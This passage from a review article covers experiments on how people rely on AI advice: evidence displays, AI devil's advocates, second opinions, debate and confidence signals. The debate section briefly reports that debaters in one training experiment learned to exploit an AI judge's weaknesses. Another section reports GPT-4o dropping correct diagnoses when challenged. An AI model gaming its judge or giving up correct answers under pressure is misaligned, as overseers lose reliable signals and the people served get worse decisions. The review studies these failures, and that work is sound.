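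People who saw a recommendation needed less evidence before saying that the theme was present, even when they could also explore alternatives. This suggests that adding alternatives to a recommendation does not cancel its influence. People who saw a recommendation, alone or with an explanation, also needed less evidence in the last ten puzzles than in the first ten, while those who saw only evidence showed no such drop.

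Benk and Miller conclude that evidence without a recommendation leaves people's threshold about where it would be without AI. However, the difference between evidence alone and a recommendation alone is only 0.10, with a 95% confidence interval of about −0.02 to 0.22 if the groups were of similar size. The case that a recommendation lowers the threshold is much stronger than the case that it lowers it more than evidence alone does. Only a recommendation with an explanation lowered the threshold clearly more than evidence alone.

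The lower threshold was not necessarily harmful either. Benk and Miller estimate the criterion without AI at 1.16, so people were very reluctant to say yes. Suppose a person's sensitivity is 1 and half the puzzles contain the theme. At a criterion of 1.16, they find the theme in 25% of the puzzles that have it, see one in 5% of the puzzles that have none, and are right 60% of the time. If the criterion falls by 0.34, they find 37%, have 9% false alarms and are right 64% of the time, so the recommendation has helped if missing a theme and imagining one are equally bad.

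We also can't tell from the change in criterion whether people resisted wrong recommendations. If the AI recommends yes more often than people would answer yes on their own, anyone who follows it will answer yes more often, and their criterion will fall. This happens whether they follow it mostly when it is right or mostly when it is wrong. Measuring overreliance and under-reliance would distinguish these cases, but Benk and Miller focused on the criterion because they think measures of reliance miss these shifts.

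Sensitivity improved in every group between the first ten puzzles and the last ten, and it improved most among participants who saw only evidence. But they also took longest, averaging 48.5 seconds, compared with 28.9 seconds for those who saw only a recommendation.

### Why the results differ

| Study | Task | Cases per person | AI correct | Evidence shown | Recommendation hidden? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
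| Le and colleagues | Price range of a house | 12 | 50% | Model's weights for each price range | Yes, in two of three groups |
| Kornowicz | Income above the median | 4 | 75% | Model's weights, with written descriptions | Yes, in two of four groups with AI |
| Benk and Miller | Theme in a word puzzle | 20 | 70% | Evidence and uncertainty to explore | Yes, in one of four groups with AI |
| Warren and colleagues | Truth of a claim | 8 | 50% | Two documents | No |

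One reason for the different results is the quality of the AI. In the house-price experiment, half of the predictions were wrong, so there were many wrong answers to avoid. In the income experiment, the AI was only slightly better than people. Someone who copied its probabilities would have improved on the average unaided score by only 0.022. The margin of error for comparing two groups was about 0.03, so even a very good display would have been hard to tell apart from no help.

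The two experiments conflict less than their conclusions suggest when similar conditions are compared. Le and colleagues' participants with a recommendation also saw the evidence for it, so the closest comparison in Kornowicz's experiment is between evidence that was always visible (0.185) and a recommendation with evidence (0.201). Evidence alone scored better by 0.016 (95% confidence interval about −0.02 to 0.05, which includes zero), not far from the 0.023 that Le and colleagues found. A recommendation without evidence, which Le and colleagues did not test, did at least as well as evidence alone in Kornowicz's experiment.

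The same difference explains the results on speed. Evidence added no time in the house-price experiment because every group had evidence to read. When some people saw only a recommendation, those who also had evidence to read took longer.

The number of possible answers may also matter. People choosing among three house price ranges could discover that two had similar support. When the question is yes-or-no, as it was for income, evidence against one answer is evidence for the other, so looking at both sides cannot reveal a possibility the person had overlooked. Diagnosis is closer to the house price task, but with many more possible answers.

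Kornowicz also points out that the house-price display showed the evidence for a low price first, while the income display showed no evidence until people asked for it. Seeing the low-price evidence first could have anchored people's estimates. Showing evidence only on request avoids this problem but lets people skip the evidence.

Pay probably does not explain why some people skipped evidence. Kornowicz offered up to £6 for four good estimates, but fewer than two-thirds of participants opened everything. Warren and colleagues paid a flat £4.50, and about the same share opened all the documents.

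Pay may have affected how carefully people stated their confidence, though. Kornowicz's bonus depended on the Brier score, which rewards honest probabilities. Le and colleagues paid a £2 bonus for at least nine correct answers out of 12, so their participants earned nothing extra for admitting doubt, which may partly explain their high confidence.

In all the experiments with published results, the participants were members of the public. Benk and Miller found that people who knew more about this kind of puzzle had higher sensitivity but no different criterion, and concluded that expertise does not protect people from the shift. But they did not test professionals doing their own job. A doctor who doubts the evidence for pneumonia can examine the woman's calf or order a scan, while the participants judging houses and incomes could not gather new evidence.

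## Arguments against the AI's answer

A doctor who has settled on pneumonia may never open the evidence for a blood clot, even if a display offers it. Several designs therefore have another person or an AI argue against the current answer. Consider-the-opposite prompts use the same idea, but they leave users to come up with the objections.

Suppose an AI diagnoses a woman with pneumonia. A devil's advocate must argue against that diagnosis, whether or not it is correct. A second adviser assesses the case separately and gives its own answer, which may also be pneumonia. With paired arguments, a single model writes the best argument it can for pneumonia and the best it can against it. In a debate, two models defend different answers and attack each other's arguments, and a person judges which answer is right.

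| Design | Argues against a correct answer | Shows the AI's own answer |
|---|---|---|
| Devil's advocate | Always | Usually |
| Second adviser | Only when it is wrong itself | Usually |
| Paired arguments | Always | Often not |
| Debate | Always | Often not |

A competent second adviser disagrees with wrong answers more often than with right ones, so disagreement alone is a reason to doubt the AI's answer. A devil's advocate objects whether the AI is right or wrong, so the doctor can learn only from the content of its objection.

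### Devil's advocates in human groups

Management researchers tested this technique with people in the role long before AI could fill it. Charles Schwenk wrote about devil's advocacy among managers in 1984, and he and Joseph Valacich later summarized the experiments. Their paper, *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, reports that groups performed better with a devil's advocate than with expert-based methods that involved no conflict. This is encouraging because unchallenged expert advice is the human counterpart of a single AI recommendation.

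Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose real opinion was unknown, one known to believe the assigned position, and one known not to believe it. Sincere dissent led to better results than all three, judged by the number and quality of the solutions people came up with.

An earlier experiment ruled out the possibility that sincere dissenters simply argue better. Spirituality & Health's *how to make the best decisions* (2018) describes how participants discussed a compensation case with people whose messages the researchers had written in advance. The dissenter's arguments were identical in both versions, but they were explained either as the dissenter's own opinion or as a devil's advocate position the experimenter had asked for. Nemeth and colleagues report that the devil's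 advocate mainly led people to think of more support for their original view.

An AI told to object resembles the devil's advocate in these experiments, while a second model that reached a different answer independently is closer to the sincere dissenter. But the experiments measured the thoughts and solutions people produced, so they do not show which kind of dissent makes people more accurate.

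### An AI as devil's advocate

*Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) tested the idea with 350 people in 120 groups of two or three. The groups predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Members first made their own predictions, then saw an AI's prediction, discussed the case and voted. The AI was right in only about 56% of cases, partly because the researchers had removed Black defendants with few earlier offences from its training data.

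In 96 of the groups, GPT-3.5 joined the discussion as a devil's advocate, challenging either the AI's prediction or the majority's first opinion. Some versions posted three short objections at the start, and others replied to members throughout.

Only the version of the devil's advocate that kept challenging the AI's prediction made groups significantly more accurate than groups without one. The gain was 0.135 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.002 to 0.269), which is at most about 7 percentage points. Chiang and colleagues compared four versions with the control group on three outcomes. With 12 comparisons, one result this close to the significance threshold could easily be due to chance.

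When the AI was wrong, none of the versions significantly changed how often groups followed it. When the AI was right, groups that saw objections to its prediction at the start followed it slightly more often than the control groups (0.20 standard deviations, −0.01 to 0.41), perhaps because weak objections reassured them. The trial therefore provides little evidence that a devil's advocate protects groups from wrong answers, and no sign that it turns them against right ones.

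The most accurate groups rated their own performance lowest, at 4.1 out of 5, compared with 4.4 in groups that saw objections to the AI only at the start. They also rated their teammates' information as less useful than control groups did. Chiang and colleagues suggest that constant argument made the discussions uncomfortable. Some people ignored the devil's advocate when it repeated itself.

*Beyond Recommender* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested a devil's advocate that argued against the person's answer without showing the AI's. The study asked 140 people to sort 20 news items into business, entertainment or politics, which people got right about 80% of the time. After giving a first answer, participants saw one of three displays: the AI's recommendation with an explanation, evidence for and against every category, or only evidence against their own answer and an alternative to consider.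 The AI was right 90% of the time for some participants and 65% for others.

When the AI was 90% accurate, people were more accurate with a recommendation than with a devil's advocate (p < 0.05) and less likely to be wrong when the AI was right (p < 0.001). When the AI was 65% accurate, the devil's advocate led to less overreliance than the recommendation (p < 0.05) but more under-reliance, and people were significantly less accurate than when they saw evidence on every category. People were better at the task than this AI, so the devil's advocate mostly argued against correct answers.

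Ma and colleagues conclude that a devil's advocate reduces overreliance and increases under-reliance however accurate the AI is. The evidence for reduced overreliance is weak for the AI with 90% accuracy, because it was wrong on only two of the 20 items. Their measure of overreliance also counts any wrong answer on the items the AI got wrong, even if it differs from the AI's answer. Participants were reluctant to keep using the devil's advocate at either level of AI accuracy.

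More recent studies have mostly used an AI devil's advocate to support outnumbered members of a group. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), a junior member said the AI made them feel less alone, but juniors described its effect on decisions as subtle and questioned whether it was worth the effort. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) compares an AI that writes its own rebuttals with one that also includes objections a junior member sends it privately. In both studies the AI argues against a human majority, so neither shows whether an AI can talk people out of another AI's mistake.

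*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) gives its AI devil's advocate a more specific task, which is to name the group's preferred job applicant, pick a rival and argue for the rival using facts from the discussion, without inventing any. This gives the group a plausible alternative as well as an objection. Offering a plausible alternative worked well in the baseball experiment.

### Second opinions

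In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) ran three experiments in which people judged whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative. An AI judged 15 of them correctly. In the first experiment, 428 participants saw the AI's answer either alone or with another online worker's answer. The researchers chose workers from a pilot study who had agreed with the AI about 77%, 50% or 30% of the time.

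A second opinion reduced overreliance and increased under-reliance in all three groups. With the workers who agreed most with the AI, overreliance fell by 12 percentage points and under-reliance rose by 6. Overall accuracy did not change significantly. At those rates, a second opinion improves accuracy only if the AI is right less than about two-thirds of the time.

The AI was usually right 75% of the time. The workers who agreed with it most disagreed with 18% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones, so when one of them disagreed, the AI was still right 57% of the time. The workers who agreed with it least disagreed with 69% of its right answers and 73% of its wrong ones. The AI was right 74% of the time when they disagreed, so their disagreement was almost no evidence that it was wrong. These workers were right only about 42% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

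When a second opinion disagreed with the AI, it lowered participants' odds of following the AI by between 60% and 75% compared with seeing no second opinion. This happened whether the AI was right or wrong and whichever workers had disagreed. Participants had no direct information about the workers' reliability and saw only an answer, without reasons. A second opinion can therefore do harm if people cannot tell how good the second adviser is. Lu and colleagues warn that someone could use misleading second opinions to turn people against a reliable AI.

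In the second experiment, 516 people saw the same kind of opinions, described as coming from either another worker or another AI. The description made no significant difference. In two of the four groups with second opinions, accuracy was significantly lower than with the AI's answer alone.

In the third experiment, with 336 people, second opinions appeared only on request. Having this option still raised under-reliance and did not significantly lower overreliance. Fewer than 40% of those who had the option ever used it. Lu and colleagues then compared the 31 people who had asked for the more agreeable workers' opinions at least once with similar people who did not have the option. Overreliance was 47% among those who asked and 61% in the comparison group, and the reported accuracies imply that under-reliance was about 20% in both.

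This is the most promising result of the three experiments but also the least secure. The researchers matched people on characteristics such as age and education, but those who ask for a second opinion may still be more doubtful or careful in other ways. Participants were also only slightly more likely to request an opinion when the AI was wrong (51% of reviews) than when it was right (47%).

*More Isn't Always Better* (2026) extends the idea to panels of three or five AIs. A single dissenting AI partly relieved the pressure to go along with the rest. But in two of the three tasks, people corrected more of their own mistakes when the panel was unanimous, so dissent can make people less likely to correct a mistake when the majority is right.

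Another option is to use the AI's answer as a second opinion without showing it to the person making the first decision. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a person and an AI each decide alone, and a second person breaks the tie if they disagree. Across ten datasets, this was more accurate than showing people the AI's advice. The AI was right 77% of the time. When it correctly disagreed with the first person, the second person often confirmed its answer, while people who saw the advice after deciding rarely changed their minds. People who saw the advice were better at rejecting the AI's wrong answers, but those were less common.

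### The case for and against a claim

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 online participants to judge 20 claims each as true or false. The claims came from a game in which people write statements to fool others. One group saw ChatGPT's verdict with an explanation. Another saw two ChatGPT explanations, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false. Other groups saw passages from Wikipedia, the passages and the verdict together, or only the claim. ChatGPT's verdicts were right 78% of the time.

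| What people saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% | 0.25 |
| Verdict with explanation | 87% | 35% | 0.74 |
| Explanations for and against | 73% | 56% | 0.76 |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% | 0.91 |
| Passages and verdict | 87% | 43% | 0.95 |

The paired explanations raised accuracy by 21 percentage points when ChatGPT was wrong and lowered it by 14 when ChatGPT was right. They would raise overall accuracy only if ChatGPT were right less than 60% of the time.

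The last column, calculated from the published averages, uses the measure from signal detection theory to show how well people distinguished ChatGPT's right verdicts from its wrong ones when deciding whether to agree. The values are almost the same for one explanation and for two. Seeing both sides made people agree with ChatGPT less often, but it did not make them better at telling when to agree. Reading the passages may have made them better at this, though the differences are uncertain with only 16 people per group.

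Si and colleagues showed participants ChatGPT's arguments for and against claims, including the false claim that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in career wins. When arguing against the claim, ChatGPT correctly ranked him fifth, but when arguing for it, ChatGPT ranked him third just as confidently, and some participants believed the false claim. In about 42% of the written comments that the researchers analysed, people had chosen the stronger argument. In another 27%, both explanations supported the same answer because ChatGPT had failed to argue the other side. That agreement was a useful clue, but people would see it less often with a better model.

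*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested the same idea with GPT-4 and harder questions. Before chatting with the model, half of the 192 participants read its arguments for both possible answers. All participants knew that the model was right most of the time, and its actual accuracy was 75%. Reading both arguments made people more accurate when the model was wrong but gave no overall advantage.

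### Debates with a human judge

In a debate, each side can point out the other's mistakes, including false statements like the one about Torre. Researchers proposed debate mainly as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. They usually compare it with consultancy, in which a judge questions one AI that defends one answer.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. AI debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy with a single AI adviser went from 61.4% to 60.0%. The final 10-point difference was statistically significant (p < 0.01). The gap was largest, at 15 points, among people who started with mainstream views, because the single adviser talked some of them out of correct answers. A single adviser also tended to make people more confident whether or not they were right.

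Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used less familiar topics, such as the safety of "mirror life". Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each wrote three short arguments. Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate (p = 0.028), but went from 51.3% to 48.8% after they heard one adviser.

The gain is less impressive than it looks because, with only two possible answers, random guessing would have raised 41.3% to 50%. The percentages are consistent with 92 judges in the debate group and 80 in the other. With groups of that size, the 9-point difference in final accuracy has a 95% confidence interval of about −6 to 24 points.

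The single adviser in this experiment was also easy to beat, because the researchers assigned it a side and it defended the wrong answer half the time. A good decision aid gives its own best answer, which is usually right. When Recchia and colleagues used a model's own answers, it was hard to do better than simply trusting the model.

In the earlier results that Carro and colleagues summarise, debate beat a single adviser when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see. Without that advantage, debate did not consistently beat having the judge answer directly. In one training experiment, debaters also learned to exploit an AI judge's weaknesses.

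### Asking a model "could you be wrong?"

Asking the AI to criticise its own answer takes less work. Hills (2025) tried this with ChatGPT-4o in July 2025, in *Could you be wrong*. When asked to match words with the names Sara and John, the model matched "family" with Sara and "career" with John. When asked "could you be wrong?", it explained that it had followed gender stereotypes. It also picked an answer to a medical question about an invented disease, then pointed out that the disease seemed to be fictional.

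In a third example, the model described the "too much choice" effect, the idea that people choose less readily or are less satisfied when they have more options. It mentioned only after the follow-up question that the effect might not be real. A review of 50 experiments had found an average effect close to zero.

Hills ran each example more than ten times with similar results, and other models behaved comparably. But no readers took part, so the demonstration doesn't show whether the extra information improves anyone's decisions. All three examples also began with a poor or incomplete answer. Researchers would have to ask the question after correct answers too to find out whether it helps people spot mistakes.

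A model may well raise objections to its correct answers too. In Lopez and colleagues' study, GPT-4o rarely defended a correct diagnosis when simulated clinicians challenged it. "Could you be wrong?" is a gentler challenge, but a truthful model should nearly always say yes, even when its answer is correct.

### Objections to correct answers

A capable model can produce a fluent argument against almost any diagnosis. Even if the AI correctly diagnoses the woman's clot, a devil's advocate can point to her fever and cough. People may then trust the AI less in general, without getting better at recognising its mistakes.

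This objection fits most of the evidence. In Si and colleagues' experiment, opposing arguments barely changed people's ability to tell right verdicts from wrong ones. In Lu and colleagues' first experiment, disagreement pushed people away from right answers about as strongly as from wrong ones. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested advice from an AI with 75% accuracy, where parts of the advice could agree or conflict. The displays changed how often people followed the AI, but not how well they told good advice from bad.

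With two possible answers, opposition raises accuracy only if

share of wrong answers it overturns / share of right answers it overturns > AI's right answers / AI's wrong answers

For accuracy to improve when an AI is right 75% of the time, people must be more than three times as likely to abandon a wrong answer as a right one. When it is right 90% of the time, they must be more than nine times as likely. The ratio was about 1.5 with Si and colleagues' paired explanations and 2 with the second opinions from Lu and colleagues' most agreeable workers. A lower ratio may be acceptable if missing a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

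One way to raise the ratio is to show objections only when the AI is likely to be wrong. Lu and colleagues and Ma and colleagues both suggest using the AI's confidence to decide when to show them. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) instead proposes showing reasons against the AI's answer when the person's trust is high. That could waste objections on correct answers, because people may trust the AI most when it is right.

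Another way is to make objections easy to check. If the AI's answer is pneumonia and the devil's advocate objects that pneumonia does not explain a swollen calf, the doctor can measure both legs and order a scan for a clot. If the objection is only that other diseases also cause fever and cough, the doctor has nothing to check, and the objection would apply just as well if the patient did have pneumonia.

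## Whether the accuracy gain survives

When an AI suggests pneumonia and the patient has a clot in the lung, a doctor who rejects the suggestion may still settle on heart failure. Rejecting a wrong answer therefore helps only if the person then finds the right one. With an AI of accuracy *a*, this gives

final accuracy = *a* × (1 − under-reliance) + (1 − *a*) × (1 − overreliance) × *r*

where *r* is the share of rejected wrong answers that the person replaces with the right one. The formula adds the correct AI answers that people accept to the wrong ones that they put right.

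In the house-price experiment by Le and colleagues, overreliance was 73.9% with a recommendation and 53.3% with evidence on every price range. Underreliance was 17.8% with a recommendation and 24.4% with evidence. The table applies these rates to AIs of different accuracy.

| AI accuracy | Recommendation, *r* = 1 | Evidence, *r* = 1 | Recommendation, *r* = 0.5 | Evidence, *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
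| 50% | 54.2% | 61.1% | 47.6% | 49.5% |
| 75% | 68.2% | 68.4% | 64.9% | 62.5% |
| 90% | 76.6% | 72.7% | 75.3% | 70.4% |

The evidence display leads to more accurate decisions than the recommendation when the AI's accuracy is below about 76% if *r* is 1, or below about 61% if *r* is 0.5. Above those thresholds, the recommendation does better. People would reach an *r* of 0.5 by picking at random between the two remaining price ranges. If Le and colleagues counted every wrong answer as overreliance, as their printed formula does, *r* is 1 by definition and the 76% threshold applies.

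Both figures are imprecise. If *r* is 1, the break-even point could be anywhere from about 63% to 94%, based on the 95% confidence interval for the difference in under-reliance alone.

The value of *r* can also depend on the display. In the meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, when the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion at once rejected it 36% of the time but answered correctly 8% of the time, so *r* was about 0.22. With cognitive forcing, people rejected it 52% of the time and answered correctly 27% of the time, so *r* was about 0.52. A list might raise *r* differently, by supplying the correct answer when a person would not have thought of it.

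The formula counts all mistakes equally. If accepting a wrong answer does three times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the break-even point for the evidence display rises from 76% to about 90%.

### Will people behave the same with a better AI?

These break-even points assume that overreliance and underreliance don't change as the AI improves. Le and colleagues' AI was right about only half of the houses, so the figures for 90% accuracy extrapolate far beyond that result.

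People seem to rely more on an AI when it is more accurate. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which people did this without being told the AI's accuracy. In another, people followed the AI more when the researchers described it as more accurate, although its real accuracy had not changed. With either display, people would then over-rely more and under-rely less on a more accurate AI.

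The break-even point depends on how the differences between the displays change. In the house-price experiment, the evidence display lowered overreliance by 3.1 percentage points for every point it added to under-reliance. To break even at an AI accuracy of 90%, it would have to lower overreliance by nine points for every point added, or by 18 if *r* is 0.5.

The accuracy gain may not survive once the AI's mistakes become rare, because people tend to miss rare things. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analysed an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous. When only 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of the cancerous ones on average, although they knew the percentage. They missed a smaller share when cancerous cells were more common. The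 students had no AI advice, but people may also overlook an AI's mistakes when those are rare.

Epping and colleagues also found a partial remedy. On a platform where people label medical images, 20% of the unlabelled cells were cancerous. People missed fewer of these when half of the feedback images were cancerous than when 20% were. Training doctors on cases with an unusually high share of AI errors might work similarly.

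A better AI may also make mistakes that are harder to correct, because it already gets the easy cases right. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-5-mini with more than 420 online participants on questions about science, facts, long texts and deception. The model got about 31% of the questions wrong. A majority of participants answered correctly on less than a third of those, or 8.9% of all questions. Making people doubt the AI's answer does little good if they cannot answer the question themselves.

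### What a new display could gain or lose

In Chanda and colleagues' dermatology experiment, the accuracy of 46 physicians rose from 70.8% to 82.6% when they were given a single recommendation and its sources. Of their 736 decisions, 110 changed from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong. Accuracy rose for 37 physicians, stayed the same for eight and fell for one.

The AI's answer was wrong in only 17 of the 23 harmful changes. A display that prevented all 17 of those changes would raise accuracy by 2.3 points, but losing 17 of the 110 helpful changes would cancel that gain. In another 44 decisions, the physician and the AI both began with a wrong answer, and the physicians corrected none of them.

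The published counts imply that the AI was right in 87.5% of the decisions, so the physicians would have done about five percentage points better by always taking its answer. With an AI this accurate, if a new display lowers physicians' accuracy by one point when the AI is right, that cancels a seven-point gain when the AI is wrong.

No group looked at the questions a second time without the AI, so some of the improvement may have come from the second look. The questions were also multiple-choice, which gave physicians the alternatives they would have to think of themselves in a clinic.

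People often do better with AI than without it, but worse than the AI alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever did better (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

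The outcome depended heavily on whether people or the AI did better alone. When people did better, the combination beat them by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI did better, the combination fell short of the AI by 0.54. In one experiment with several tasks, people alone spotted 55% of fake hotel reviews correctly, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. For photographs of birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI.

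Showing the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference across the experiments. The analysis did not examine the effect of lists or evidence displays. AI has improved a great deal since 2023, so adding a person probably now lowers accuracy on more tasks.

Two newer analyses qualify this result without overturning it. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed the same 74 papers in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* and found that participants were told the right answer after each case in only ten of them. With such feedback, people working with AI did 0.12 standard deviations better than the better of the two alone, and without it they did 0.17 worse. The difference is uncertain (95% credible interval −0.01 to 0.69), and none of the experiments assigned feedback at random.

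Feedback seemed to matter most when the AI explained its answers. The combination did 0.30 better with explanations and feedback, but 0.31 worse with explanations alone. Most of the experiments on alternative displays gave people no feedback during the test, so their results may understate how well people could learn to use a list or a set of evidence.

*Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combined studies of clinicians working with language models. Clinicians using a model did not consistently outperform the model alone, and the researchers describe the evidence as preliminary and highly uncertain.

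### The case for one answer

A single recommendation is quick to read, and a doctor with many patients waiting would need a good reason to use something slower. At the average speeds in Benk and Miller's experiment, someone could finish about 125 word puzzles in an hour with a recommendation and 74 with evidence alone, with no clear difference in accuracy.

People also often reject good advice. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), participants tried to detect deception with help from an AI that was right 90% of the time. They were right 76% of the time, but would have been right about 89% of the time if they had followed every prediction.

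Specialists can be even harder to persuade. In an experiment described in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists switched to the AI's answer in only 139 of the 1,384 cases where they were wrong and it was right. They gave up their own answer in 82 of the 569 cases where they were right and the AI was wrong. They therefore missed 1,245 chances to correct a mistake, about 15 times the number of right answers they gave up. A display that made these doctors more sceptical of the AI would help them keep their right answers, but it would probably also make them miss more corrections.

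Offering alternatives does not reliably work better than giving a single recommendation, even when the AI is poor. In the sepsis trial, the AI did worse than unaided physicians, yet physicians who saw its single recommendation did at least as well as those who saw a list of options.

Taken to its conclusion, however, this argument favours removing the person, because someone who accepts every answer adds nothing to the AI's accuracy. It is worth involving a doctor for cases where she knows something the AI does not, such as that the patient's calf is swollen, and in those cases the display has to leave her willing to disagree.

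### Showing how reliable the answer is

Another option is to keep one answer but show how reliable it is. In Qazi and colleagues' trial with 72 physicians, showing the model's benchmark accuracy together with a traffic-light rating for each case raised scores by 7.6 percentage points.

The AI was wrong in half of the trial's cases, so the warnings had many chances to help. If the whole gain came from those cases, accuracy on them rose by about 15 points. With an AI that is wrong in one case out of ten, the same effect would add about 1.5 points overall, and less if the ratings also made physicians reject correct answers. No group saw a list or an evidence display instead, so the trial cannot show which remedy works better.

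The trial also did not separate the effects of the two signals. The benchmark accuracy is the same for every case, so it can raise or lower physicians' trust in the model in general. A rating that changes from case to case can make them doubt a wrong answer and still accept a right one, but only if it is usually worse for wrong answers. A rating based on other language models will miss mistakes that those models also make.

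Other tests of confidence signals have been less encouraging. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reviews several of them. In one, people struggled with the same cases in which the AI had low confidence, so their decisions did not improve. In another, when answers were worded with hedges, people accepted fewer of them but were no more accurate. In a third, stated confidence affected people's beliefs about an answer, but the accuracy they had observed had a stronger effect on whether they accepted it.

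*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) likewise found that the AI's confidence poorly predicted whether people switched their answer. Three studies that Kokje and colleagues review showed people the AI's score for how similar two faces were, which gave them more information than "match" or "mismatch". The scores did not reduce overreliance on wrong advice in any of these studies.

Practice may make the signals more useful. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), people judged whether an AI was right and learned the truth immediately. They improved even when the AI was overconfident or when researchers reversed the signal so that higher confidence meant lower accuracy. Doctors rarely get such prompt feedback, because it can take days to find out whether a diagnosis was correct.

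### One answer or several

A mixed display shows a single recommendation when the AI is likely to be right and something else, such as several options or evidence, when it is not. Prediction sets do this automatically when they shrink to one answer. The formula gives the amount of accuracy such a display could add.

Suppose an AI is right in 90% of cases. It is confident in 80 of every 100 cases and right in 97% of those, and it is unsure in the other 20 and right in 62% of those. With Le and colleagues' rates and *r* at 1, showing a recommendation in every case gives a final accuracy of 76.6%, and showing evidence in every case gives 72.7%. Showing the recommendation when the AI is confident and the evidence when it is unsure gives 77.3%. This mixed display beats the plain recommendation by less than one point because the two differ only in the 20 unsure cases.

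Xu and colleagues found a similarly small gain in practice. They used GPT-5-mini's answer directly when the model was confident. For the 191 questions on which it was least confident, they showed people its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. On the 122 of these questions that they kept for testing, people's accuracy rose from 28.4% without help to 38.3% with it. The model alone scored 37.7%, a difference of less than one question. Across the full test of 952 questions, the best version of the system combining people's and the model's answers scored 69.3%, compared with 68.9% for the model alone.

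People who saw two answers improved mainly when the model's preferred answer was right. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points in those cases, and by a non-significant 5.3 points when that answer was wrong. They also anchored on the first answer and discounted the second, even when the second was correct. The radiologists who saw lists of five diagnoses behaved similarly. No group saw only one answer to these hard questions, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the second answer helped.

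The larger obstacle was knowing when to ask people. On the 122 hard questions, someone who always knew whether to trust the model or the unaided people would have been right 53.3% of the time. The model's confidence was too poor a guide to get close to that figure. On the questions about deception, it separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

Another option is to show nothing when the AI is unsure, as *Just how sure are you?* (2026) proposes for medical images. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested a version of this with 259 clinicians. Hiding potentially harmful predictions reduced the overall damage from wrong advice, but clinicians missed more conditions that were present. They may have taken a missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong. The researchers used the true diagnoses, with some deliberate errors,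 to choose which predictions to hide, whereas a hospital would have to rely on the AI's confidence.

Designers can instead let people decide when they want help. Kokje and colleagues asked 80 people whether pairs of photographs showed the same face, with an AI that was right 92.5% of the time. In half of the trials the AI's answer was always visible, and in the other half people could press a key to see it, which they did 27% of the time. Overall accuracy was about the same either way.

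People did slightly better with the AI's answer always visible when it was right, and somewhat better when they had to ask for it when it was wrong, although the latter difference was not significant. The AI was wrong on only 12 face pairs, so the experiment could easily have missed a real benefit. People who asked for the answer also followed it more readily than people who saw it automatically, which limits how much protection asking provides.

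The display can also adapt to how much a person trusts the AI. In the experiments in *Adjust for Trust*, giving reasons against the AI's answer only at moments of high trust reduced overreliance by 10–23% and improved accuracy by 8–20% at those moments. Giving the reasons every time helped less, and in one task people were less accurate than when they got no reasons, perhaps because they stopped reading the reasons carefully.

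*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) divided people by how often they had followed wrong AI answers in the first half of a session. Those who had overrelied on the AI tended to do so again in the second half, so a system could identify them early. Making them answer hard questions before seeing the AI's answer improved their accuracy. Other participants were usually faster and about as accurate when they saw the AI's answer immediately. The researchers analyzed existing data and did not test an adaptive system on new people.

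### Experts and beginners

The same display can affect people differently depending on how much they know. Xu, Hu and colleagues tested this in two experiments, reported in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (2025; published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026). In one, 623 members of the public judged whether photographs showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. In the other, 153 primary care physicians named up to three possible diagnoses for a range of skin conditions. Everyone saw a single AI prediction with its confidence, and some also saw a heat map, similar images or an explanation written by a language model.

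Members of the public improved their accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8% with the AI, which was right about ten of every 12 images. A written explanation made them follow the AI's advice more, whether the advice was right or wrong.

| Display | Change when AI was right | Change when AI was wrong | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +4.8 points |
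| With written explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points | +7.7 points |

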